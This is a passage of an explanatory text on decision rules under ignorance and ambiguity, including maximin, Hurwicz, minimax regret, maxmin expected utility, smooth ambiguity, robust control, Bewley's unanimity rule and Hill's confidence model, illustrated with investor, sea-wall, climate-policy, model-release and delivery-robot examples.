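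Maximin and Hurwicz's rule can also select a different act when a payment is added that doesn't depend on the choice. Suppose the investor will receive an extra 25 in scenario 3, whatever she buys. The worst payoff of f2 rises from 2 to 27, while that of f1 rises only from 23 to 25, so maximin now selects f2 instead of f1. With α at 0.5, Hurwicz's rule selects f3 instead of f4. The extra payment leaves every difference between two stocks in the same scenario unchanged, so regrets stay the same and all the averages rise equally. Defenders of maximin can reply that the payment removes the danger that made f2 unattractive. That is a fair point only if what matters is how badly things can turn out in total, rather than the difference the choice makes.

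Hurwicz's rule considers only the best and worst outcomes of each act. Suppose that, across 100 states, one act yields 0 in the first state and 100 in the other 99, while another yields 100 in the first state and 0 in the rest. The two acts are tied for every value of α. The rule can also penalise hedging. With α at 0.25, acts that yield (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) are each worth 0.75. A coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.5 in each of the first two states and 0 in the third, so its value under the rule is 0.375. Someone who is content with either act would therefore give something up to avoid letting a coin decide, even though the coin can only lead to one of the same two acts.

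### Conditions that no rule can satisfy together

Since every rule has an embarrassing example, mathematicians turned to general conditions. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made an axiomatic study of the rules for the RAND Corporation, and most later discussions use his conditions. In plain words, the main ones are:

| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz, α below 1 | Laplace | Minimax regret |
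|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering: the rule ranks all the available acts, without circles. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry: the names and order of the acts and states do not matter. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domination: an act that is better in every state ranks higher. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction: adding an act does not change how the others rank. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bonus invariance: adding the same amount to every act in one state changes nothing. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
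| Column duplication: splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hedging: a mixture of two tied acts is at least as good as either. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Maximax is Hurwicz's rule with α at 0, so it has the same entries in the table. The examples above demonstrate every failure listed there. Laplace's rule fails column duplication, as the split scenario shows, although TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) list that condition among those that every rule meets.

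No rule can get a "yes" in every row. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a short proof of a closely related result. That result uses dominance in the stronger sense assumed so far, on which an act is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in one.

1. Take two states and two acts that pay (2, 1) and (1, 2). By symmetry, they are tied.
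2. Split the second state in two. The acts now pay (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). By column duplication, they are still tied.
3. Add a third act that pays (2, 2, 1). It differs from (1, 2, 2) only in that states 1 and 3 have changed places, so by symmetry those two are tied. By row adjunction, it makes no difference that other acts are available.
4. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) are tied. But the second is better in state 2 and equal elsewhere, so by dominance it is strictly better.

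Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid this contradiction because they violate the stronger form of dominance. Both rank (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) equally, because each has a best outcome of 2 and a worst outcome of 1.

Bonus invariance rules that out. It lets us subtract 2 from both acts in state 1, and 1 from both in each of the other states, without changing their ranking. The tie in step 4 then becomes a tie between (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so an extra unit in state 2 is worth nothing. By symmetry, the same holds for every other state. Adding the units one state at a time gives a tie between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), although the second is better in every state. This violates even the weak form of domination in the table.

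At least one condition must be dropped, and which one largely determines the rule. The lecturer at TU Delft thinks that row adjunction matters most for engineering and policy, bonus invariance less, and column duplication not at all, and therefore favours Laplace's rule. Ken Binmore considers column duplication indispensable. He asks why, if we know nothing about the states, we should treat the two halves of a split state as two equally likely states.

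Gustafsson argues that this objection to Laplace's rule would also count against every rule that meets his other conditions, because all of them are sensitive to how one divides the states. Leximin, for example, refines maximin by breaking ties between worst outcomes with the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. It respects the stronger form of dominance. It treats (2, 1) and (1, 2) as tied, but after the split it ranks (1, 2, 2) above (2, 1, 1), because the former's second-worst outcome is 2 and the latter's is 1.

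A principled way of dividing the states would solve the problem. Gustafsson considers counting two states as different only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably create an enormous number of states, since one can imagine an act whose outcome depends on whether there is life on Mars. His argument shows that other rules share this problem with Laplace's. That is a modest defence of Laplace's rule, because an investor who wants to use it still has to decide how many scenarios there are.

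### When only the best and worst outcomes count

Hurwicz explored what follows if we keep column duplication, in discussion papers for the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute. He later published a tidier version of his main result with Kenneth Arrow. Their theorem concerns which acts a person may choose from a menu, and it has four conditions:

- If some of the acts chosen from a large menu are also on a smaller one, those are exactly the acts chosen from the smaller menu.
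- Relabelling the acts and the states does not change which acts are chosen.
- Deleting a duplicate state does not change which acts are chosen.
- An act that dominates a chosen act is also chosen, and an act that is dominated by a rejected act is also rejected.

Together with some technical assumptions, these imply that the choice depends only on the best and worst outcomes of each act.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, an essay on a philosophy blog, gives a simplified proof that an act's intermediate payoffs don't affect its rank. The proof uses a ranking of acts instead of a set of choices. Stock f4 pays 22, 76 and 25 in three states, and the essay compares it with two imaginary stocks that pay (22, 76, 22) and (22, 76, 76). If the two identical states in each imaginary stock are merged, both stocks pay 22 in one state and 76 in the other.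 They are then tied by symmetry, so by column duplication they were also tied before the merger. In every state, f4 pays at least as much as the first stock and at most as much as the second, so it ranks between them and must be tied with both. The same argument works if the 25 is replaced by any payoff from 22 to 76.

The theorem supports a larger family of rules than Hurwicz's, including maximin and maximax, although Denœux considers it a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule in particular. As the blog essay points out, the weight on the worst outcome need not be fixed and could depend on how far apart the two extremes are.

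The essay also notes that a slightly stronger dominance condition would make the conditions inconsistent. The current one requires only that an act at least as good in every state rank at least as high. If an act that is also better in some state must rank strictly higher, then (22, 76, 76) must rank above (22, 76, 22), and the conditions conflict in the same way as in Gustafsson's proof.

Some of the discomfort with ignoring intermediate payoffs comes from tacitly assuming likelihoods. Someone who thinks that 99 good states must outweigh one bad one is treating the number of states as evidence, and Hurwicz could reply that a different description would have divided the same possibilities into just two states. If she has a reason to regard the 99 as more likely, she is not ignorant, and she can use the methods for comparative likelihood. But raising f4's payoff in scenario 3 from 25 to 76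 would improve f4 without making it worse in any other scenario, however likely scenario 3 is. A ranking that satisfies these conditions gives that improvement no weight, which makes the ranking hard to defend.

### The case for minimax regret

The economist Jörg Stoye found conditions that lead to minimax regret. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, restate them for acts in Anscombe and Aumann's sense, which yield a lottery in each state. Within any menu, the ranking has to meet all of Anscombe and Aumann's conditions except independence. Symmetry holds, and a mixture of two tied acts is at least as good as either. The remaining conditions concern changes to the menu:

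- The menu does not affect how the person ranks two acts that each give the same lottery in every state.
- If a person mixes every act on the menu with the same further act, in the same proportion, the ranking stays as it was.
- Adding or removing an act that is never strictly the best in any state does not affect the ranking of the others.

The condition on mixing is the one that maximin violates. It works like bonus invariance, because mixing the same act into all the others raises or lowers them together in each state. Apart from a change of scale, mixing in an act that cancels the best available payoff in each state subtracts 49, 96 and 25 from the payoffs in the investor's three scenarios. This leaves every stock with minus its regret. Minimax regret applies maximin to these adjusted payoffs and favours f2, whose worst adjusted payoff is −26.

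These conditions weaken row adjunction. Under them, adding an act can reverse a choice only if the act raises the best available payoff in some state, as the stock that pays (0, 100, 0) does.

Gulko and Leung show how much depends on that last condition. Their own rule, maximin safety, measures how far an act is above the worst available act in each state and picks the act whose smallest margin is largest. They obtain it by replacing "never strictly the best" with "never strictly the worst" and keeping everything else. Four rules can then make four different choices:

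| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 9 | Maximax |
| a2 | 3 | 6 | Maximin safety |
| a3 | 2 | 7 | Minimax regret |
| a4 | 4 | 4 | Maximin |

Maximin safety fits some behaviour that regret cannot explain. In one experiment, 36% of 106 people preferred a good pen to $6. When another 115 people could also choose an ugly pen, 46% took the good pen and 2% took the ugly one. Adding the ugly pen could not change anyone's regrets, because it was inferior to the good one, but it gave the good pen a margin over a worse option, which maximin safety counts in the good pen's favour.

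Gulko and Leung think that their rule is about as reasonable as minimax regret. Their rule is hard to accept as advice because it would let a shopkeeper steer a customer by stocking bad products. But someone can also steer a choice made by minimax regret, by adding an act that is excellent in one state and poor in the others.

The economist Charles Manski thinks that a planner should judge a decision rule by its consequences rather than by the appeal of its axioms. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers planners who cannot credibly assign probabilities to the states and want a decision that works uniformly well across them. Maximin ranks acts only by their worst possible outcomes. Regret measures how far a decision falls short of what a planner who knew the true state could have achieved, and so how much the planner loses by not knowing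 it.

His main example is a choice between two medical treatments when the data only put bounds on each one's average outcome. L and U are the lowest and highest averages the evidence allows for a treatment, and any combination of values for the two treatments is possible. If everyone gets treatment A, the largest regret is U_B − L_A, because B might be at its best while A is at its worst. If everyone gets B, it is U_A − L_B. Suppose, with invented figures, that survival is between 50% and 60% under A and between 45% and 90% under B. Maximin favours A, because its worst case is 50% and B's is 45%. Minimax regret favours B, because A could be as much as 40 percentage points worse than B, while B could be at most 15 points worse than A.

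If the planner can give different treatments to different patients, minimax regret recommends a mixture. The share that should receive B is

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)],

which is 40/55, or about 73%, in this case. If B is 40 points better, the 27% of patients on A lose an average of 40 points each, which lowers overall survival by about 10.9 points. If A is 15 points better, the 73% on B lose 15 points each, which also comes to about 10.9. That is less than the 15 points at stake if everyone gets B. Maximin would still give everyone A. Manski values the mixture because it balances two possible errors, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better.

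This is the most persuasive argument for regret, at least where a planner can divide the choice. A sea wall cannot be divided this way, because 73% of a wall would not give a town 73% of the protection. In the 1950s the statistician Herman Chernoff also objected that nobody had shown that a fall in utility from 5 to 3 is as regrettable as a fall from 11 to 9. Manski's planner can answer that the numbers measure social welfare, so equal differences are equal losses. An individual who finds losses worse when she is already badly off has to include that in her utilities before calculating regrets.

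### Testing policies over many scenarios

The rules so far apply to a given short list of acts and states. Robust decision making is a procedure for larger problems, often under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that connects acts to outcomes, or the value of the outcomes. Analysts first choose a set of candidate policies. They run each one through many scenarios on a computer, look for the conditions under which it does badly, then revise it and run it again. Policy analysts at RAND have often used regret in this work.

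A small example for the town with the sea wall shows why the last two steps matter. The figures below are invented costs in millions of dollars, so lower is better. Each scenario combines a low or high flood with little or much new building on the seafront.

| Policy | Low flood, little building | Low flood, much building | High flood, little building | High flood, much building | Largest regret |
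|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| Low wall | 10 | 10 | 30 | 110 | 70 |
| High wall | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Low wall and a limit on building | 10 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 15 |

Of the three policies the town considers at first, the high wall has the smallest maximum regret. But the low wall does badly in only one scenario, when a high flood hits a built-up seafront. That suggests a fourth policy, a low wall with a limit on building. If the seafront would otherwise have filled up, the limit costs 15 in lost development but keeps flood damage at 20. The limit halves the largest regret. The five rules could not have produced this policy, because they only rank the acts they are given.

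Analysts also have to choose a measure of robustness, which raises the same disputes as before. Besides the largest regret, a common measure is the share of scenarios in which a policy meets some minimum standard. For the investor's stocks, f1 and f4 tie at a standard of 20, since both meet it in all three scenarios. At a standard of 30, f2 does best, meeting it in two scenarios, and at a standard of 80, f3 does best. The share also depends on how many scenarios of each kind the analysts include. It can be read as a probability of success only if the scenarios are equally likely, so it has the same weakness as Laplace's rule.

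Climate policy is one of the main applications. Economists evaluate it with integrated assessment models, which link emissions to warming and warming to economic damage. Many such models exist, and economists have no agreed way to choose among them. Manski describes his 2021 work with Sanstad and DeCanio, which applied minimax regret to several climate models, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

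In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 model structures by combining published components for population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and climate damage. They found the best emissions path for each structure, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then evaluated every policy under every structure and ranked the policies by their largest regret. They had probabilities for the parameters within each structure, so they averaged over those and used regret only for uncertainty about which structure to use.

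The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Across the 100 structures, peak warming under the chosen policy averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas some of the 10,000 pairs reach 5°C. The chosen policy ends emissions earlier than most mainly because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases mostly come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

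Rennels and colleagues compare this with a policy that maximises expected welfare when all 100 structures are equally likely. That policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they conclude that averaging over models may lead to more warming than a robust approach. Yet when they rank the candidates by average regret instead of largest regret, the winner also reaches zero in 2050. This is puzzling because ranking by average regret is normally equivalent to Laplace's rule. The average of the best available payoffs is the same for every act, so the act with the lowest average regret has the highest average payoff. For the investor, f4 is best by both measures. Aversion to regret alone therefore cannot explain the difference of nearly thirty years, which must come from how they convert welfare into regret or from the equal-weights policy not being one of the 100 candidates.

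The 2050 date also depends on which structures are on the list. Listing a structure twice would not change the largest regret, but removing the structures with lasting damage to growth would remove most of the worst cases and probably favour a slower policy. Analysts who use minimax regret don't have to say how likely those structures are, but they have to decide whether they are credible enough to include.

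## Ranking acts with a range of probabilities

Evidence often excludes some probabilities without singling one out. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the chance of red is 1/3, while the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. A person betting on the urn would ignore what she knows about red if she used maximin, and would assume something she does not know if she gave black and yellow equal chances. She can avoid both mistakes by ranking her acts with the whole set of probability assignments that the evidence leaves open.

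A set of probabilities contains more information than a separate range for each event. In every assignment in the set, the chances of black and yellow add up to exactly 2/3. This can't be worked out from the two ranges alone, which are both 0 to 2/3.

### Ranking acts by their lowest expected utility

Let b be the chance of black, so the chance of yellow is 2/3 − b, and let the $100 prize have a utility of 1.

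| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A person who ranks the bets by their lowest expected utility makes the usual choices, preferring red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability fits these choices because the worst case differs from bet to bet. The worst case for the bet on black is an urn with no black balls, and for "red or yellow" it is an urn with no yellow balls.

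Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this into a general theory. If C is the person's set of probabilities, the value of an act f is

V(f) = the lowest EU_p(f) of any p in C.

With only one assignment in C, this is ordinary expected utility. With every possible assignment in C, it is maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler kept Anscombe and Aumann's other conditions but replaced independence with two new ones. Certainty independence requires that a person's ranking of two acts stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third act that yields the same lottery in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either.

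The urn example shows why the first condition covers only mixtures with constant acts. Mixing a bet on black with a bet on yellow offsets the uncertainty about the number of black balls, but mixing it with a sure payment does not. Each bet has a lowest expected utility of 0, while a half-and-half mixture of the two has an expected utility of ½ × 2/3 = 1/3 however many balls are black.

In the proof, certainty independence implies that adding the same utility to an act in every state raises its value under V by that amount, and that doubling all its utilities doubles its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that a mixture of acts is worth at least the average of its parts. Any function with these properties is the lowest of a family of weighted averages, and each set of weights is a probability assignment. The set C of these assignments is unique if it is closed and contains all mixtures of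 its members.

The theorem derives C from a person's choices, so C may reflect their attitude as well as their evidence. A person who acts as if black had a chance between 1/9 and 5/9 may have seen some draws from the urn, or may be less cautious than someone who uses the full range.

The manager whose bets pointed to a range from 1% to 6% can apply the rule to the release decision. If p is the probability of serious misuse, releasing the model has an expected utility of 1 − 31p under the invented utilities. This is 0.69 at 1% and −0.86 at 6%. Holding back is worth 0, so it ranks higher under the rule. The lower end of the range does not affect this comparison, which is one reason many theorists find the rule too pessimistic.

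### Rules that use more than the worst case

Schmeidler's other model gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. A larger event never gets a smaller weight, but weights need not add up as probabilities do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with weights of 1/3 for red, 1/9 each for black and yellow, 4/9 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". With outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the value of an act is

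V(f) = u(x₁) + v₂[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + vₙ[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where vᵢ is the weight of the event that the act yields xᵢ or better. The person starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement in proportion to the weight of getting at least that much. For example, suppose a bet yields utilities of 0 on black, 50 on red and 100 on yellow. Its value is 0 + 4/9 × 50 + 1/9 × 50, or about 27.8.

These weights lead to the same choices as maxmin expected utility with a chance of black between 1/9 and 5/9. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that such a match exists whenever the weights are convex, which means that v(A) + v(B) never exceeds v(A or B) + v(A and B). Weights that are not convex can describe someone who likes unknown odds, or who likes them for some events and dislikes them for others. But the theory needs a weight for every event except the impossible and the certain one, so three colours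 require six weights and nine states require 510.

A simpler way to soften the worst case is to apply Hurwicz's rule to expected utilities:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

It produces the usual urn choices if the pessimism index α is above one half. For the release decision, with probabilities from 1% to 6%, it favours release if α is below about 0.45. Ellsberg proposed mixing the lowest expected utility with the expected utility under the person's best guess, giving the best guess a weight ρ that reflects her confidence in it. With a best guess of 2%, his rule favours release if ρ is above about 0.69.

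Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smooth model in 2005 that uses the whole set. The person gives each probability assignment p a second-order probability μ(p), which measures how likely she thinks p is to be the right one. She then ranks acts by

V(f) = the sum over all p of μ(p) × φ(EU_p(f)),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, she in effect averages the assignments into a single probability and maximises expected utility. If φ curves downwards, like a square root, bad possibilities count for more than equally large good ones, and she dislikes unknown odds.

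Suppose the manager thinks 1%, 2% and 6% are equally likely to be the right figure for serious misuse. Their average is 3%, so if φ is a straight line, release has a value of 0.07, slightly better than holding back. With φ(x) = −e⁻ˣ, release is as good as a sure utility of −0.17, so she holds back. The smooth model separates her beliefs (μ) from her dislike of ambiguity (φ). But it requires someone who could not name a single probability of misuse to assign a probability to each candidate figure.

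Robust control starts from a single reference probability q that the person only half trusts. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the method to economics from engineering. The person looks for the probability that makes each act look worst, but pays a penalty for moving away from q:

V(f) = the lowest value, over all p, of EU_p(f) + θR(p, q).

Here R(p, q), called relative entropy, is the sum over states of p(s) × ln[p(s)/q(s)]. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. A low θ means little trust in q. If q is 2% and θ is 20, the worst case for release is a probability of about 8.8%, where the expected utility is −1.72 and the penalty is 1.29, so release is worth −0.43. If θ is 100, it is worth 0.28. The decision changes at a θ of about 34, and few managers could say whether their trust in 2% is above or below that. Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking which alternatives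 would be hard to tell apart from the reference using the available data. This is sensible in macroeconomics but not much help where there are no data.

Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised this in 2006 to variational preferences, which allow other penalties. Maxmin expected utility is the case with no penalty inside the set and an infinite one outside it.

The next table applies each rule to the Ellsberg bets, with invented settings. In every row, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3.

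| Rule | Black | Red or yellow | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 0 | 0.33 | A set of probabilities |
| Non-additive weights, as above | 0.11 | 0.44 | A weight for each event |
| Best and worst case, α = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.53 | A set and a pessimism index |
| Ellsberg's rule, best guess of 1/3 for each colour, ρ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | A set, a best guess and confidence in it |
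| Smooth model, square root, chance of black equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.64 | Second-order probabilities and a curve |
| Robust control, reference of 1/3 for each colour, red fixed, θ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.59 | A reference probability and a penalty |

All six rules reproduce the usual choices, so we cannot tell from those choices which rule a person follows, let alone which one she should follow.

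### Leaving some acts unranked

These rules rank every pair of acts, even when the evidence is mixed. Truman Bewley's unanimity rule of 1986 instead ranks two acts only when every probability in the set agrees on the ranking. According to Hill (2016), Bewley dropped completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's conditions, kept the others, including independence, and so replaced the single probability with a set.

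Denœux gives his investor evidence that amounts to two bounds. Scenario 1 has a probability of at least 40%, and scenario 3 has a probability between 10% and 40%. The expected utilities of the four stocks then have these ranges:

| Stock | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| f1 (37, 25, 23) | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| f2 (49, 70, 2) | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| f3 (4, 96, 1) | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| f4 (22, 76, 25) | 22.3 | 49.3 |

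Under every probability that fits the bounds, f2 is better than f4 by at least 0.4, even though their ranges overlap substantially. Comparing the ranges doesn't show this, because the probability that is worst for f2 is not the one that is best for f4. Unanimity also ranks f2 above f3, but not above f1. If scenario 1 has probability 60% and scenario 3 has 40%, f1 is worth 31.4 and f2 is worth 30.2. The investor is left with f1 and f2. Any weighted average of the lowest and highest values is higher for f2, because both values are higher for f2 than for f1.

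When a person cannot rank two acts, Bewley proposes inertia, which means she keeps the status quo unless some alternative is better under every probability in her range. An investor who owns f1 or f2 keeps it, but one who owns f4 would swap it for f2. With a range from 1% to 6%, a developer that has not released its model holds it back. If it had already released the model to customers and could still withdraw it, with the same utilities at stake, it would leave the model in use on the same evidence. Inertia may describe institutions quite well, but recommending it requires a reason other than the probabilities for favouring the status quo, such as the money or effort needed to change course.

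Two other rules identify the acts that a person may choose from a menu, and each may permit more than one. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an act if some probability in the set makes it at least as good as every alternative. The statistician Peter Walley's rule, maximality, permits an act unless a single alternative is better under every probability in the set. Every E-admissible act is maximal, but some maximal acts are not E-admissible.

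Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, all with the same strain of an infection, and can order one of three drugs. Suppose also that the probability that the strain is A is between 20% and 80%.

| Drug | Cures if strain A | Cures if strain B | Expected cures at 20% | Expected cures at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Drug B | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Broad drug | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

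The broad drug is maximal, since it beats drug A at 20% and drug B at 80%, so neither alternative is better at every probability in the range. It is not E-admissible, because at every probability either drug A or drug B is expected to cure at least 50 patients.

Levi's supporters can say that the broad drug is a poor choice by any probability the clinic takes seriously. Walley's can reply that the clinic doesn't know which of the other two drugs is better, and that it cannot order "whichever is better". Maxmin expected utility supports Walley's side, since it selects the broad drug, whose lowest value is 40, against 20 for each of the others. Levi also considers security, but only after he has removed the broad drug, which is the safest. He first keeps the E-admissible acts, then those among them that best keep options open, and then looks for the highest minimum utility among the acts that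 remain.

The two rules no longer disagree if the clinic can order both drugs and give each to half its patients. That guarantees 50 cures, so both rules reject the broad drug. In general, the rules agree when a person can also choose any mixture of the acts on the menu. When she can't mix them, Walley's rule seems better, because Levi's can rule out a hedge without determining which riskier act she should choose instead.

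Maximality is also easier to compute. With ten acts, Denœux's method requires 90 pairwise comparisons, while E-admissibility requires solving an optimisation problem for each act. Interval dominance, an even more permissive rule, rejects an act only if its highest expected utility is below another act's lowest. It rejects none of the investor's four stocks, and it would not reject even a copy of f2 that paid 1 less in every scenario.

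None of these rules explains Ellsberg's results by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they permit either bet in each of his two choices.

### A ranking to defend and a ranking to act on

In 2010, Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler proposed that a person use two rankings. They call a preference objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. The objective ranking may be incomplete because the evidence may not settle every comparison, but the subjective ranking has to be complete because she has to act.

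In the objective ranking, one act is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in a set. Two conditions connect this ranking to the subjective one. Consistency requires the decision maker to keep, when she acts, every preference that she can defend to others. Caution requires her to treat a sure outcome as at least as good as an uncertain act if she cannot show that the act is at least as good as the outcome.

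These conditions lead to maxmin expected utility with the same set of probabilities. Suppose an act's lowest expected utility across the set is m. The act is at least as good as any sure utility up to m under every probability, so by consistency she ranks it at least as high. For any sure utility above m, some probability makes the act worse, so by caution she ranks the sure utility at least as high as the act. She must therefore rank the act equal to a sure utility of m.

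The developer could tell outsiders that the evidence, which gives a range from 1% to 6%, supports neither option, and then hold back the release out of caution. This is more candid than announcing a single probability chosen to fit the decision. But the theorem relies mainly on caution, which the objective ranking doesn't require. A bolder developer could accept the same evidence, keep every preference that it can defend, and complete its ranking with a lower pessimism index. Both developers would then know that they disagreed about policy and not about the facts.

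### Weighting the probabilities by the evidence

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) combines a set of probabilities with regret. In its example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. The fall breaks one cupcake if the stairs are ten feet high and ten cupcakes if they are fifteen feet high. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check.

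| Act | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Regret, one broken | Regret, ten broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

If the robot uses a single probability, a small change in it can change which act is best. Checking is best if the two heights are equally likely, continuing is best if the lower height has a probability of 51%, and going back is best if the higher height does. Halpern and Leung instead give the robot two probability assignments, one for each height. For each act, the robot calculates the expected regret under each assignment and takes the larger figure. Checking has the smallest maximum, 4,999, compared with 10,000 for either continuing or going back.

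Now a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The robot should now think ten breakages less likely. But if it updates each probability assignment separately, one still gives probability 1 to a single breakage and the other still gives probability 1 to ten. Checking would still minimise maximum regret even if the passer-by had found 990 intact cupcakes.

Halpern and Leung solve this by giving each assignment a weight w_p between 0 and 1 and ranking acts by

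the largest value, over all p, of w_p × (expected regret under p).

After an observation, they multiply each weight by the probability that its assignment gave to that observation, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The report had a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake was broken and about 0.35 if ten were, so the weights, which both started at 1, become 1 and about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing is now about 3,900, while checking stays at 4,999 and going back at 10,000, so the robot should continue. About 74 intact cupcakes would have been enough to change its decision.

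With equal weights, the rule is ordinary minimax regret over a set of probabilities. As evidence accumulates, the weights usually concentrate on one assignment, and the rule approaches expected utility. This requires a stable process behind the observations. If someone tosses a different coin each time, earlier tosses don't help identify the right assignment for the next one.

Under weighted regret, mixing the same act into every act on the menu does not change how the acts are ranked. Maxmin expected utility gives up this form of independence. But as with ordinary regret, the ranking of two acts can depend on what else is on the menu. Before the passer-by's report, the robot would continue instead of checking if the menu also included an option that paid 20,000 with one breakage and −20,000 with ten, even though it would not choose that option.

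### Are the bounds any less arbitrary?

Someone who cannot defend a probability of 2% may find it no easier to defend a range from 1% to 6%. Halpern and Leung make this complaint about unweighted sets, asking why the robot should consider a breakage rate of 0.001 or 0.01 but not some other rate. An unweighted set counts some probabilities fully and ignores the rest. Under maxmin expected utility, the choice of act can depend on exactly where the set ends. Raising the upper bound on serious misuse from 3% to 3.5% lowers the worst-case value of release from 0.07 to about −0.09.

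Sometimes the bounds are not arbitrary, as in Ellsberg's urn, where they follow from the number of balls. In other cases they can be rough, as long as the whole range clearly lies on one side of the break-even point. But arbitrariness is still a problem when a doubtful bound lies close to that point.

Weights, second-order probabilities and penalties remove the sharp line by letting a remote possibility count a little instead of fully or not at all. A small change in the inputs then causes a small change in an act's value, but the user has to justify more numbers. This reply works best when the weights come from data, as they do for the robot after the passer-by's report.

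Brian Hill accepts that there is no single correct set of probabilities. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019), he starts, as Ellsberg did, from the fact that two estimates of one half can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A single set cannot represent this difference because it makes confidence all or nothing. You hold a judgement if it is true under every probability in the set, and otherwise you don't hold it.

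Hill replaces the set with a series of nested sets. He compares them to a scientific community with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all the professors, then all active researchers, and so on. A judgement shared by the leading scientists alone deserves some confidence, and one shared by the whole community deserves a lot. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin similarly proposed ignoring probability assignments whose reliability fell below a chosen threshold. Hill's version only requires reliability to be ranked, not measured in numbers.

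The next step is to adopt the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it plays a role in the decision. High stakes therefore call for wide sets of probabilities. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) gives the example of an engineer whose data place a reactor component's probability of failure between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at 95% confidence, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at 99%. One might use the narrower range for a minor decision and the wider range for a grave one.

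His main example is a regional governor who approves a factory because meteorologists put the chance of its fumes reaching nearby farms at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor then considers genetically modified maize on the same site. The chance of its pollen reaching the farms is the same, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times larger, and he is no longer willing to rely on the estimate.

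Hill restates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are.

| Bet | If blue | If red | Lowest expected value, at most 10,000 red | Lowest expected value, at most ten red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | $9,989.90 |
| Large | $10 million | −$1 billion | −$100,000 | $9,989,900 |

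The governor accepts the small bet, relying on his advisers, and refuses the large one, relying only on what he knows for certain. If he values money in proportion to its amount, maxmin expected utility rules out this pair of choices, because with a fixed set of probabilities, multiplying every payoff by a thousand multiplies the bet's value by a thousand and leaves its sign the same. His choices violate the certainty independence axiom. Hill also shows that an ambiguity-averse user of the smooth model cannot match a governor who values every bet with a possible loss above $10 million by the 10,000-ball limit.

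In Hill's 2013 model, the stakes of an act are its worst possible outcome. A function called the cautiousness coefficient assigns a set of probabilities to each level of stakes, and the person then applies maxmin expected utility with that set. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) includes a version that leaves two acts unranked when the person's confidence is too low for the stakes.

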